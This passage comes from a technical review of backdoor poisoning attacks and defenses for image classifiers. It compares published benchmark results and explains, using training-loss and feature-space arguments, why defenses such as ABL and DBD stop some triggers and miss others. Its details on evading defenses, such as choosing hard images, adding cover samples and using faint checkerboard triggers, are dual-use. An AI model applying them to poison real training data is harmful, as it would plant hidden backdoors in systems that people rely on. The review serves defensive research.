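Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Secure Transfer Learning*. They froze an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, trained a small classifier on top of it to recognise traffic signs, and applied ABL to the classifier. With BadNets, ABL isolated 392 examples, none of them poisoned. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 46.7%, while the ASR fell only from 91.1% to 64.9%. Even when they isolated 7,841 examples, only 146 were poisoned. ABL depends on the network learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones, which no longer happened with a frozen encoder. The GCB paper used a different setting, but the low accuracy there would make sense if ABL had isolated the wrong examples for some other reason.

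### How independent the two tables are

The group's two papers give different results for ABL, but most of the other columns match. For ASD, D-BR, MSPC and ReBack, the clean accuracies and ASRs are identical to the first decimal for all nine shared attacks. Separate training runs don't agree that closely, so these must be the same results printed twice. They therefore don't independently confirm that ASD fails on SIG or that D-BR fails on GCB.

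In the PIPD columns, eight of the nine ASRs are identical and the ninth differs by 0.1 points, but the GCB paper's clean accuracy is exactly 0.7 points lower for every attack. Two sets of training runs would be very unlikely to differ by a constant.

The poison rate for the shared columns is also unclear. If the runs used 5%, as reported in the comparison of eleven attacks, then the GCB paper's 1% default can't apply to those columns, and its table mixes results at different rates. The ABL and ASD results in that table may therefore not be directly comparable.

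EP's results also differ between the two papers. In the GCB paper, it leaves SIG at 83.6% instead of 12.5% and SSBA at 99.9% instead of 10.5%. Both papers report that EP fails against GCB, so that finding is much better supported than its apparent success against clean-label attacks.

The CIFAR-100 results, also from the GCB paper, are a better check because they come from another dataset. With ABL, the attack success rate was 0.0% for SIG and 96.2% for GCB; with DBD, it was 92.2% for SIG and 1.3% for GCB. This closely repeats the crossed pattern. DBD also failed again on Blend, at 97.3%. ABL again greatly reduced accuracy, with a CA of 51.4% under SIG, compared with about 70% for an undefended network.

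Some of the exceptions did not hold on CIFAR-100, where DBD reduced BPP to 0.2%, and ABL reduced BPP to 13.5% and WaNet to 4.7%. Only IAB still got past ABL, at 63.3%. Results for dirty-label attacks seem to depend more on the dataset and settings than those for SIG and GCB.

### What other groups found

For SIG, outside results clearly support the 0.4% ASR after ABL from the comparison of eleven attacks over the 50.1% in the GCB paper. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports in an appendix that ABL cut SIG's ASR from 94.2% to 0.4%. ABL's inventors had found 0.1% under a different setup.

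In the same test by Wu and colleagues, however, ABL reduced CTRL's ASR only from 91.3% to 66.5%, whereas Xu and colleagues found that ABL reduced it to 2.4%. Wu and colleagues then strengthened both CTRL and SIG by choosing which target-class images to poison. They preferred images that a network repeatedly learns and then forgets during training, which serves the same purpose as LC's pixel changes. With this selection, ABL left CTRL with an ASR of 85.8%, up from 66.5%, but reduced SIG's to zero.

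*Checkerboard* (2026) reports an even higher ASR after ABL for its clean-label attack, 97.6% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 91.4%. The high accuracy rules out the kind of collapse that makes the GCB paper's ABL results hard to interpret. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, the attack's ASR after ABL was 84.4%. Loss-based defenses therefore catch some clean-label attacks but not others. ABL reliably catches SIG and did well against LC in two papers, but research groups disagree about how well it works against CTRL, and it fails to stop *Checkerboard*.

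DBD's results on Blend also vary between groups. Zhu and colleagues found an ASR of 5.1% after DBD, while Xu and colleagues found 100%. Their BadNets results are close, at 1.8% and 2.6%, so a faulty copy of DBD is unlikely to fully explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller network, a WRN-16-1, and poisoned 10% of the data instead of 5%. The strength of the blended picture may matter more. Huang and colleagues mixed it in at 10% when they first tested DBD, whereas Wu and colleagues use 20% by default. An encoder should pick up a more visible picture more easily. Until someone varies only the strength, the safest conclusion is that DBD can fail completely on Blend but doesn't always.

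The two groups report similar results for ASD against Blend, at 2.0% and 5.3%. Their results for ABL differ more, at 16.2% and 4.4%, but ABL removed most of the attack in both cases.

None of these outside comparisons includes FLIP or GCB, so the evidence here for the clean-image half of the crossed pattern comes from a single group, which invented one of the two attacks. But that half has stronger theoretical support than the other, at least for DBD.

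Nearly all the comparisons also use the same target class on CIFAR-10, which limits how far they generalise. Xu et al., Wu et al. and Zhu et al. all chose the first class, "airplane". When Wu et al. varied the target class on CIFAR-100, the ASR of one clean-label attack ranged from 46.6% to 96.3%. Agreement among the CIFAR-10 results is therefore weak evidence of how a defense would perform if the target were another class, such as "cat".

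### A review of 183 defenses

Most of these comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new attack or defense, so their authors have some interest in the result. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", introduces no new method. It covers 181 papers on backdoor defenses published at nine leading security and AI conferences since 2018, though the 2025 count was incomplete, and adds two older defenses that many later papers use for comparison. For each of the 183, it records the attacks, datasets, networks and poison rates in the experiments, and what the defender was assumed to know.

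The typical paper tested its defense on three datasets and between one and five attacks. More than 73% of papers used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used the much larger ImageNet-1K. BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, were the most common attacks. Only about 5% of papers reported how long the defense takes to run.

Abad and colleagues write that clean-label attacks were "largely overlooked". One clean-label attack, SIG, is still among the five attacks that papers test most often, so a defense tested on any clean-label attack may well have been tested on SIG. Results on SIG are a poor guide to how a defense handles other clean-label attacks. ABL removes SIG almost completely in most tests, but it removes little of CTRL in one test and almost none of Checkerboard in another.

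The review divides attacks into dirty-label and clean-label, and in both the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images. This classification leaves out clean-image attacks such as FLIP and GCB.

The review is less consistent about attackers who know about the defense. According to its introduction, papers almost never test a defense against such an attacker, but by its own count, about 58% consider one. The two statements may rest on different standards for a proper test.

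Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They tested 16 defenses against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four kinds of network and poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. Their clean-label attack was Narcissus, which optimises its trigger. Wu and colleagues report that it can reach an ASR of 99% on CIFAR-10 with only 25 poisoned images.

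Narcissus was among the hardest attacks to remove without ruining the classifier. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD cut the attack success rate (ASR) of attacks with simple added triggers to 1% or less while keeping an accuracy of 60% to 70%. The defenses that lowered Narcissus's ASR the most did so by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. The best compromise, Trap and Replace, left an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. Methods that inspect a finished network for signs of a backdoor detected successful BadNets attacks but missed Narcissus.

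The defenses had even more trouble with larger datasets. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift kept the ASR below 1% with a usable accuracy (about 71%), and it did so against BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Several defenses, including ABL, ruined the classifier there. On CIFAR-100, ABL's average accuracy fell from 79.9% with no poisoning to 53.1% at 5% poisoning and 17.9% at 20%. These results make the low accuracies in the GCB paper seem less unusual. ABL seems to need settings that suit the data, and its defaults don't always work.

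Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defense to see how much the results varied by chance. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR varied widely between runs for more than half. Xu and colleagues give a single figure for each combination of attack and defense, with no measure of spread. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.4% and 97.5% across a whole group of attacks, so the broad difference between ABL and DBD is probably real. But a single middling value, such as the 49.6% for SIG under D-BR, could easily differ in another run.

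These testing habits undermine many claims of general protection. In the comparison of eleven attacks, all eight existing defenses cut BadNets to 4.3% or less, but each left at least two other attacks above 50%. A paper that tested only BadNets and one or two similar attacks could have presented almost any of the eight as a general solution.

In their review, Abad and colleagues ran every defense with its default settings for fairness, and they accept that this probably underestimates several of them. They did not test DBD, ASD or D-BR. Their experiments show that protection against one attack often doesn't extend to another, but the results can't confirm or refute the crossed pattern.

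## Measurements of training loss

In the comparison of eleven attacks, ABL removed SIG's backdoor and left FLIP's at full strength. ABL assumes that poisoned samples have unusually low losses early in training. Several groups have measured those losses, and the measurements explain most, but not all, of the benchmark results.

### Where clean-label images rank

Xu and colleagues ranked the training examples by their loss under partly trained versions of the victim model for three attacks, LC, SIG and CTRL. In all three, the ranks of the triggered images dropped during training and then stayed low. Xu and colleagues' own defense uses the losses after the fifth epoch.

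A rank shows how many other examples have a lower loss, which is what matters to ABL, but not how much lower those losses are. In each of these attacks, the attacker altered 2,500 of 50,000 images. If every altered image had a lower loss than every clean one, the altered images would fill the lowest 5% of the ranking. ABL isolates only the lowest 1%, so some altered images can have higher losses as long as that 1% consists mostly of triggered images.

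The corrected argument about clean-label triggers predicts this direction. In a striped airplane image labeled "airplane", the airplane and the stripes both indicate the label. In BadNets, the picture and the square indicate different labels, and the loss falls only once the network relies on the square.

The curve for LC is the most informative of the three. LC makes its images harder to classify before adding the pattern, so their losses could have ended up high or low. They end up low, which means the pattern more than offsets the added difficulty within a few passes.

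### Why relabeled images have a high loss

Xu and colleagues mapped the losses of individual examples in a partly trained model. SIG's poisoned samples looked much like those of BadNets, but FLIP's had high losses.

When FLIP relabels a truck photograph "deer", it leaves the image unchanged. About three quarters of the truck photographs keep their true label and train the network to classify such images as trucks. To fit the false labels too, the network has to learn features that separate the relabeled trucks from the rest, without an added square or wave to make this easy. It eventually learns such features, since the attack works, but the loss stays high until then.

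A small example shows the effect on ABL. It uses invented probabilities that are plausible for a network a few passes into training, because the published curves for these attacks show ranks rather than raw losses.

| Image | Attached label | Probability of that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airplane | Airplane | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Airplane with SIG's stripes | Airplane | 0.95 | 0.05 |
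| Untouched truck, relabeled | Airplane | 0.08 | 2.53 |

Suppose the training set has 50,000 images, 2,500 of them poisoned with stripes, and ABL isolates the 500 images with the lowest loss. Suppose also that 2,000 striped images and 950 easy clean images have a loss below 0.1. If the two groups are evenly mixed in that range, about 340 of the 500 isolated images will be striped. Unlearning the isolated images breaks the link between the stripes and "airplane".

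If the striped images are replaced with relabeled ones, and only 25 of those have a loss below 0.1, about 13 of the 500 isolated images will be poisoned. A random draw of 500 would contain 25 poisoned images, so ABL would do worse than if it had ignored the loss. It would then unlearn about 487 easy, correctly labeled photographs and leave nearly all the false labels in the training set. This fits ABL's benchmark results on FLIP, where the attack success rate (ASR) did not fall and clean accuracy (CA) dropped by five points.

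### GCB's trigger is weak in training and strong at test time

GCB seems at first to contradict this explanation. In the GCB paper, Xu and colleagues tracked the attack's ASR on test images during training on CIFAR-10. It reached nearly 100% in four epochs. BadNets took eleven, and FLIP took more than 20 and remained unstable after that. If ABL catches whatever the network learns fastest, it should catch GCB before BadNets, but it stops BadNets and has no effect on GCB.

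Measuring the training images separately from the test images resolves the contradiction. Xu and colleagues also tracked how often the network assigned the relabeled training images to the target class, and this rate lagged well behind the test ASR. ABL uses the losses on the training images, not the redrawn test images, so it cannot detect a fast rise in test ASR.

The lag likely occurs because GCB's trigger is weaker in the relabeled photographs than in the redrawn test images. Suppose a partly trained network gives a truck photograph a raw score for "truck" that is 3 higher than its score for "airplane", and all other classes are negligible. If a weak colour cast in the photograph adds 2 to the airplane score, "airplane" still trails by 1 and has a probability of 0.27, so the loss under the false label "airplane" is 1.31. If the stronger trigger in the redrawn version adds 6, "airplane"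 leads by 3 and has a probability of 0.95. The network can therefore misclassify the test image with confidence while its loss on the training photograph is still high.

The four passes are weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' claim that GCB's backdoor is easier to learn than BadNets', because part of GCB's speed comes from the extra strength of its trigger at test time, which BadNets doesn't have.

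A two-dimensional map of the victim's features gives this account some further support. The relabeled photographs were scattered among the clean ones, while the redrawn test images were more concentrated. Xu and colleagues say that the map fits their explanation but does not establish the cause. A more direct test would be to add redrawn images to the training set with the target label and see whether ABL isolates them.

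A weak training trigger can't fully explain why ABL fails. Like GCB, CTRL uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time, half as strong in the original experiments, yet its training losses still fell early. Unlike GCB, CTRL uses no false labels. GCB's colour cast has to overcome the evidence of a clearly visible truck, whereas CTRL's trigger only adds to evidence that already supports the label.

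### Deleting the examples with the highest loss

If relabeled images have high losses, a defender could reverse ABL's rule and delete the examples that the network fits worst. This is a standard way to find labeling mistakes, and it requires almost no computation once the victim model has been trained.

Dey and Islam tested loss-based detection on FLIP with 1,500 flipped labels, using each example's loss under the fully trained victim model. When the attack made the model classify trucks as "deer", the AUROC was 0.893, so a random flipped example had a higher loss than a random clean one about nine times in ten. For dogs classified as "cat", it was 0.757. Ranking examples by the difference between the model's raw score for the attached label and its highest raw score for any other label gave almost the same results.

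Only 3% of the examples are poisoned, so even with an AUROC of 0.893, most of the images a defender deletes are clean. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the truck attack, the defender has to delete 14,382 clean images, or 30% of the clean data. Fewer than one in eleven of the deleted images is poisoned. The dog attack requires deleting 29,393 clean images, or 61%.

The area under the precision-recall curve shows the problem more clearly. It averages the share of flagged examples that are poisoned as the defender flags more of the dataset. Random guessing would score about 0.03 here, while flagging examples by their loss scored 0.355 for the truck attack and 0.102 for the dog attack.

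The dog attack is probably harder to detect because dogs and cats look alike. Many correctly labeled dogs and cats have a high loss, and a dog mislabeled "cat" is less of a contradiction than a truck mislabeled "deer".

ABL's own rule, which treats low loss as suspicious, would do far worse than guessing on this model. Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so by the same figures it would score 0.107 and 0.243. However, ABL measures the loss early in training, whereas Dey and Islam measured it after 200 passes, when the network had had plenty of time to fit the false labels. An earlier measurement might separate FLIP's labels better, but the network would also have learned fewer of the clean images by then, so the defense might still lose almost as much clean data.

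Deleting high-loss examples does not help against SIG. Its poisoned images have some of the lowest losses in the dataset, so they would be among the last the filter removes.

### Training methods built for wrong labels

Several training methods developed for ordinary labeling mistakes also depend on the loss, but do more than delete the worst-fitting examples. Self-paced learning (SPL) starts with low-loss examples and gradually adds harder ones. DivideMix sorts the examples into low-loss and high-loss groups, then continues training without the high-loss group's labels. Bootstrap mixes each attached label with the network's own prediction, so a label to which the network assigns a low probability counts for less.

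These are three of the five methods that failed to stop GCB on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues also tested all five on CIFAR-100. The table gives the ASR in percent, with a 3% poison rate for the FLIP variant.

| Training method | GCB, CIFAR-10 | GCB, CIFAR-100 | FLIP variant, CIFAR-10 | FLIP variant, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 96.7 | 78.2 | 64.9 |
| SPL | 100 | 78.2 | 9.4 | 48.8 |
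| PRL | 100 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 47.9 |
| Bootstrap | 100 | 93.9 | 14.3 | 94.4 |
| DivideMix | 100 | 86.7 | 24.4 | 64.5 |
| MentorMix | 100 | 92.7 | 35.6 | 80.3 |

Xu and colleagues write that GCB keeps an ASR near 100% across all these methods. That is true on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 SPL lowered the ASR to 78.2%, which is still high enough to make the attack serious.

The results for the FLIP variant are much less consistent, so a defender couldn't pick one of these methods in advance and rely on it. SPL nearly removed the attack on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if the flipped examples have high losses and enter training late, but it also lowered clean accuracy by six points. On CIFAR-100, Bootstrap and MentorMix made the attack stronger than ordinary training did.

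DivideMix failed against GCB, even though DBD, a similar method, removed most of GCB's backdoor. Both methods remove the labels of high-loss examples and continue with semi-supervised learning. But DBD computes its first losses on features learned without labels, while DivideMix first trains normally for a short period on all the labels. GCB needs only about four passes to become effective, so the backdoor may already be in place when DivideMix first sorts the examples.

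Xu and colleagues also tried CleanLab, a tool that uses a model's predicted probabilities to find likely labeling errors. CleanLab didn't effectively isolate GCB's relabeled photographs, which received confidence scores similar to or higher than those of many clean images. Xu and colleagues caution that the result applies to the model, data and settings they used, and that other ways of cleaning labels might succeed.

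Together, the training curves and the CleanLab result suggest how GCB evades both loss-based defenses. The model fits GCB's relabeled photographs too slowly for ABL to isolate them early in training, but by the time CleanLab examines them, it fits them well enough that they don't look mislabeled. FLIP's labels are apparently easier to detect, at least in the truck attack.

### Harder images, and the puzzle of CTRL

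The early fall in loss is also less reliable for clean-label attacks than the curves for LC, SIG and CTRL suggest. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ABL left most of CTRL's backdoor intact, and it removed less of it when they chose which images to poison.

To choose among the target-class images, they train a network on clean data and count, for each image *i*, how often its prediction changes from the target class to some other class *m*. Writing *N*(*i*, *m*) for that count, one version of the score is

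score(*i*) = Σ over *m* of *wₘ* *N*(*i*, *m*),

where *wₘ* is 1 minus the share of all such changes that go to class *m*. The weights favour images that the network confuses with unusual classes as well as common ones. The attacker then adds the trigger to the images with the highest scores.

Choosing hard images to poison makes clean-label attacks considerably stronger. With the BadNets trigger and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, random images gave an ASR of 37.2%. Selecting images by an unweighted count of changes raised it to 71.7%, and the best weighted count raised it to 82.1%. Wu and colleagues give the same explanation that Turner and colleagues gave for LC, which is that a hard image makes the network rely on the trigger. The same selection weakened dirty-label attacks, which fits this explanation. A cat labeled "airplane" is already harder to fit than any real airplane, so choosing odd-looking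 images does not help.

The results don't show that hard images generally help an attack evade ABL too, even though their losses start higher. This table gives the ASR in percent before and after ABL.

| Clean-label attack | Random images | Selected images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets trigger | 18.8 → 0 | 56.2 → 14.0 |
| Blend trigger | 57.6 → 15.1 | 77.9 → 3.9 |
| SIG | 94.2 → 0.4 | 97.2 → 0 |
| CTRL | 91.3 → 66.5 | 96.5 → 85.8 |

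With selection, more of the attack survived for BadNets and CTRL, and less for Blend and SIG. When Wu and colleagues also changed the colours of the BadNets and CTRL triggers to make them more effective, the undefended ASR rose to 87.5% and 97.1%, but ABL reduced both to below 2%. A stronger trigger seems to lower the loss faster, as the ABL paper had reported, and this can outweigh the difficulty of the images.

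CTRL remains unexplained, though the number of poisoned images may matter. Xu and colleagues altered 2,500 images, while Wu and colleagues altered 500 in several of their other CIFAR-10 experiments. If Wu and colleagues also used 500 for CTRL, their network would have seen the trigger a fifth as often in each pass and might have learned it later. But ABL removed SIG in their tests under the same conditions. Perhaps a network needs more examples to learn CTRL's faint colour pattern than SIG's stripes. Plotting loss curves for CTRL at several poison rates would be a simple way to check.

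### Checkerboard: a clean-label attack whose losses stay high

The attack in *Checkerboard* evades ABL almost completely, and in this case the losses have been published. Its trigger alternately lightens and darkens neighbouring pixels, by at most 10 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. It adds α(−1)^(*u*+*v*) to the pixel in row *u* and column *v*, where α is the trigger's strength.

The pattern comes from a calculation rather than from training. Let δ be any candidate pattern and Σ the covariance matrix of pixel values in natural photographs, which records how they vary together. Adding αδ to every photograph shifts the whole collection, and the shift is easiest to distinguish from natural variation when

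(α²/2) δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

is large. This favours patterns that photographs rarely contain. The attacker doesn't know Σ, so the paper substitutes a simple assumption that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness. The task then becomes to choose values *gᵢ* between −1 and 1 that maximise

λ Σ (*gᵢ* − *gⱼ*)² + β Σ *gᵢ*²,

where the first sum covers all pairs of adjacent pixels, the second covers all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. Both sums are largest when every pixel is at the opposite extreme from its neighbours, which gives a checkerboard.

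Networks learn this pattern from very few images. Poisoning 20 airplane images, or 0.04% of CIFAR-10, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.7%, and poisoning a single image gave 74.4%. Random noise of the same maximum strength on 20 images gave 0.6%, and SIG gave 0.4%, but SIG reached 92.5% with 500 images at its usual strength.

ABL left the ASR at 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and made equally little difference on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every stage of ABL, the poisoned images had losses similar to or higher than those of clean images, so ABL isolated clean images instead of poisoned ones.

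On CIFAR-10, ABL would have worked poorly even with a perfect ranking, because it isolates 500 images and only 20 are poisoned. The other 480 would be clean, and the poisoned images would contribute just 4% of the average loss that ABL tries to raise. The ImageNet subset is a fairer test because the attacker poisoned 520 images, or 40% of the target class, and ABL's 1% would have had room for all of them. Their losses still did not stand out. The poisoned images made up only 0.4% of the whole training set, compared with 5% in the experiments on SIG, LC and CTRL. A trigger that appears so rarely in each pass may have too little influence on the weights to lower the loss early.

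The result weakens the idea that an easily learned trigger must be detectable by its low loss. A model can learn Checkerboard's trigger from a few examples, but the losses of those examples do not fall unusually fast, as ABL requires. In most earlier attacks, the trigger could be learned from a few examples and their losses also fell unusually fast.

Three other loss-based defenses also failed on CIFAR-10, even with some trusted images. ESTI trains two models and looks for a separate low-loss group during training, but the ASR was still 97.2%. ASSET tries to give the poisoned images a high loss. It flagged 25% of them but also 38.5% of the clean images, which is worse than choosing at random. Confusion training (CT) adds deliberately mislabeled images so that the network can no longer fit ordinary images but can still fit triggered ones. It found none of the poisoned images. According to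 *Checkerboard*, the added label noise masked the faint pattern, so the poisoned images had high losses too.

Blurring the test images worked much better than any of these. Moderate or strong blur cut the ASR to almost zero on CIFAR-10 because it averages the light and dark pixels together. An attacker can respond by using squares two pixels wide and poisoning 100 images, which raised the ASR under blur to between 51% and 71%.

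### When the trigger doesn't settle the label

An attacker can also slow the fall in loss by adding cover samples to the training set. These images contain the trigger but keep their correct label, so the trigger no longer always predicts the target class.

Suppose 2,500 triggered images are poisoned with the false label "airplane", and another 2,500 triggered images, the cover samples, keep their correct labels, none of which is "airplane". A network that relied only on the trigger could at best give "airplane" a probability of 0.5, so the poisoned samples would have a loss of 0.69, above the threshold of 0.5 that ABL uses to hold clean examples back. To reduce the loss further, the network has to learn what distinguishes the poisoned images from the cover samples, which takes longer. With only 250 cover samples, the trigger alone would support a probability of 0.91 and a loss of 0.10, well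 below the threshold.

The noise images in dynamic attacks have this effect. In IAB, for instance, each noise image carries a pattern made for a different image and keeps its correct label, so the network has to learn whether the pattern matches the image. This may be why IAB evaded ABL. Xu and colleagues mapped IAB's losses and found that the noise images made the poisoned samples harder to pick out, although noise images alone do not create a backdoor.

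A defender might examine activations inside the network instead of the loss. FLARE, a defense published in 2025, collects unusually strong activations from all layers of the victim model and searches for dense clusters of images that differ from the rest. In *Checkerboard*'s tests, it found none of the poisoned images on either CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet subset. The poisoned images were too scattered to form a cluster, and FLARE treats scattered images as harmless to avoid false alarms.

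## Measurements of what self-supervised features keep

Unlike ABL's network, DBD's encoder trains without labels, so it can learn a backdoor only from the images. How well DBD works therefore depends on what information about a trigger the encoder's features retain and where images with the trigger lie in feature space.

### How a trigger comes to resemble a class

In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues explain how a trigger can enter an encoder without labels. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger *r* to an airplane photograph *x*. They assume that the encoder *f* gives the triggered image *x*\* a mixture of the features of both:

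*f*(*x*\*) = (1 − α) *f*(*x*) + α *f*(*r*),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. Training increases the similarity between the features of two altered views of *x*\*. If a plus sign marks the second view and the dot is a product that is large when two lists of numbers point the same way, the similarity is

(1 − α)² *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺) + α² *f*(*r*)·*f*(*r*⁺) + α(1 − α) [*f*(*x*)·*f*(*r*⁺) + *f*(*r*)·*f*(*x*⁺)].

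The first term grows when the encoder gives two views of an airplane similar features, which is the purpose of the training. The second grows when the encoder detects the trigger in both views. The bracket grows only when the trigger's features become more like the airplane's. Training increases the whole sum, so it also moves the trigger's features towards those of airplanes. When the attacker later adds the trigger to a truck, the truck's features move towards those of airplanes too.

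The mixing formula holds only approximately, as Li and colleagues note, and the calculation leaves out the part of training that pushes different photographs apart. But the calculation suggests why an attacker should put the trigger on images from only one class. If the same trigger appeared on trucks, birds and ships, training would pull it towards all three classes. Many dirty-label attacks put the trigger on several classes, so their triggers should not end up tied to any particular one.

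Variety within the class seems to help the attacker. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, poisoning randomly chosen target-class images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 85.3%. Poisoning the most typical ones, those nearest the centre of the class in feature space, gave 57.1%.

### Measuring the overlap

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average similarity between a triggered image from another class and a clean image from the target class:

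average similarity ≥ α − ε / (2(1 − α)),

where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.09 at α = 0.1 and 0.8 at α = 0.9, but it drops below zero at α = 0.99. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls, so they measured it.

They took 800 clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and made ten altered views of each. For each of 1,000 triggered images, they found the 100 views with the closest features and measured what share came from the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, in training and at test time together, that share rose from zero to 100% and then gradually fell back to zero. The ASR followed the same pattern, but at higher trigger strengths. In a network trained with labels, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there.

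A very strong trigger makes triggered images resemble one another more than they resemble airplanes. This doesn't hurt the attack in supervised training, because the label connects the trigger to the class. An attacker who can't rely on labels needs a trigger strong enough to affect the features but weak enough that they still represent the airplane.

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, the same group (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared training with labels to contrastive training, the family of self-supervised methods that includes SimCLR. They added a frequency trigger like CTRL's to target-class images only. After training with labels, the poisoned images formed a cluster apart from the ordinary target-class images, even though both had the same label. After contrastive training, the two sets of images overlapped heavily.

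In supervised training, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, as ABL requires. The contrastive loss fell at about the same pace on both, across three datasets and three training methods, so a defender can't simply apply ABL's rule to a self-supervised encoder's loss.

Detectors that look for unusual features have similar trouble. In the CTRL paper, a detector called SCAn caught 97% of images with a patch trigger in a supervised model, at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It caught 63% of images with CTRL's trigger in a supervised model and 28% in a self-supervised encoder. *DEFUSE* (2026) still describes most detectors built for supervised models as ineffective on self-supervised ones.

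### From the features to the classifier

An encoder outputs features rather than class labels such as "airplane", so the backdoor takes effect only when someone trains a classifier on those features. DBD trains this classifier in its second stage, using every label and keeping the encoder frozen.

Suppose the training set has 50,000 images, including 5,000 airplanes. A trigger appears in 2,500 of the airplane images, and one of the encoder's features, *r*, is 1 for these images and 0 for all others. A linear classifier adds up the weighted features to get a score *s* for "airplane", and the probability of that label is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The weight on *r*, *w*, starts at zero.

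Suppose the other features already give each triggered airplane a score of 1.39, so *p* is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. Raising *w* initially reduces the loss on each of these images at a rate of 1 − *p*, or 0.2, which adds up to 500 over the 2,500 images. The loss on the other 47,500 doesn't change, because their *r* is zero. Since raising *w* doesn't increase the loss on any image, training keeps raising it. When *w* reaches 3, the triggered airplanes have a score of 4.39, a probability of 0.99 and a loss of 0.01.

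A truck with a score of −4 gets an "airplane" probability of 0.02. Adding the trigger raises the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27. If the attacker doubles the trigger's strength at test time, so that *r* is 2, the score becomes 2 and the probability 0.88. Every label in the example is correct. CTRL makes the encoder place triggered trucks among the airplanes, but that isn't necessary here as long as some feature records the trigger.

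Training the whole network afterwards doesn't reliably undo this. At CTRL's usual test strength, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 86.3% when they trained only a classifier on the encoder, and 71.7% when they also trained the encoder. DBD's third stage also trains the whole network, on data that still contains the triggered images.

### Correct labels, or triggers that survive?

Xu and colleagues attribute DBD's failures on clean-label attacks to the correct labels, but in their comparison DBD also fails on Blend and BPP, which use false labels. Blend and BPP, like SIG and CTRL, use a trigger that covers the whole picture, so random cropping can't remove it.

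The two explanations apply to different stages of DBD. If the encoder's features contain information about the trigger, the second-stage classifier can learn to associate the trigger with "airplane", whether the labels are true or false. The poisoned samples then have low losses and keep their labels. This is probably how Blend evades DBD.

A clean-label attack can get past DBD even if the encoder ignores the trigger completely. An airplane image with added stripes and the label "airplane" looks correctly labeled, so it is likely to keep its label. The third stage then trains the whole network on that image and label, and the network can learn the stripes from the pixels. Correct labels therefore help an attack get past DBD, but an attack can also succeed without them if its trigger survives in the features.

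Removing the label from a striped airplane may not help either. In a study of semi-supervised learning, *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023) added a faint grid to 100 unlabeled target-class images in CIFAR-10, or 0.2% of the training data. With MixMatch, the semi-supervised method in DBD's last stage, the ASR was 96.8%. The network learns the target class from ordinary images, correctly guesses that class for the images with the grid, and then trains on those images with its guess as the label.

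That result suggests that SIG could survive DBD even if the defender removed the label from every striped image. The type of trigger still mattered, because a small patch on target-class images reached only 15.3% in the same test.

Putting SIG's stripes on trucks labeled "airplane" would help separate the two explanations. If DBD failed on those images too, the fact that the stripes survive in the features would be enough to explain SIG's success. If DBD caught them, SIG's correct labels would matter more.

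### Where the encoder puts poisoned images

Sabolić and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders on poisoned datasets and found that most dirty-label triggers hardly changed an image's features. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, an image's features before and after adding the trigger were much closer together than those of two different images from the same class. Images of trucks with the trigger therefore stayed close to other truck images in feature space, as DBD assumes. Sabolić and colleagues call such attacks non-disruptive.

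LC was disruptive, meaning that its images lay apart from every class. This is not unique to clean-label attacks, since BadNets was also disruptive when Sabolić and colleagues used a larger trigger, a logo 32 pixels wide, on a 30-class subset of ImageNet.

They built a defense, GSSD, on this distinction. It estimates for each class *y* a density *p*_*y*(*z*), which is high where the features *z* of images labeled *y* are common. Each image in a suspected target class then gets the score

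*s*(*z*) = *p*_*y*(*z*) / max over *y*′ ≠ *y* of *p*_*y*′(*z*).

A triggered truck labeled "airplane" has a low score, because the density for "truck" is high at its position. An LC image has a high score, because no class except the poisoned one has much density at its position. GSSD first identifies the type of attack, then removes the images at the suspicious end of the ranking. If the attack is non-disruptive, it also relabels the removed images with the best-fitting other class and briefly trains on them, so that the network learns from examples such as a triggered truck labeled "truck" to ignore the trigger.

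In the GSSD paper's CIFAR-10 tests, the defense reduced the ASR of all seven attacks to 1.4% or less, including LC's to 0.06%. Its clear weak point is that it must first identify the target class. When BadNets altered only 0.1% of the training set, GSSD didn't find the class and left the ASR at 99.1%, while DBD cut it to 2.5%. GCB can succeed with a similar number of false labels, so GSSD might miss its target class at that rate too.

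Sabolić and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.7% for Blend and 0.01% for LC against DBD, whereas Xu and colleagues found that both attacks survived almost intact. For Blend, Sabolić and colleagues mixed in the second picture at 10%, the same strength as in DBD's original tests. The low ASR at this strength fits the idea that DBD fails only when the blended picture is strong enough for the encoder to record it.

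The LC result suggests that DBD's original success against LC did not depend on having "cat" as the target class. Sabolić and colleagues used "airplane", as Xu and colleagues did, and DBD still stopped the attack. Sabolić and colleagues poisoned 25% of the class, compared with 50% for Xu and colleagues, so the amount of poison is now a likelier reason for the different outcomes, although the strength of the pixel changes may also have differed.

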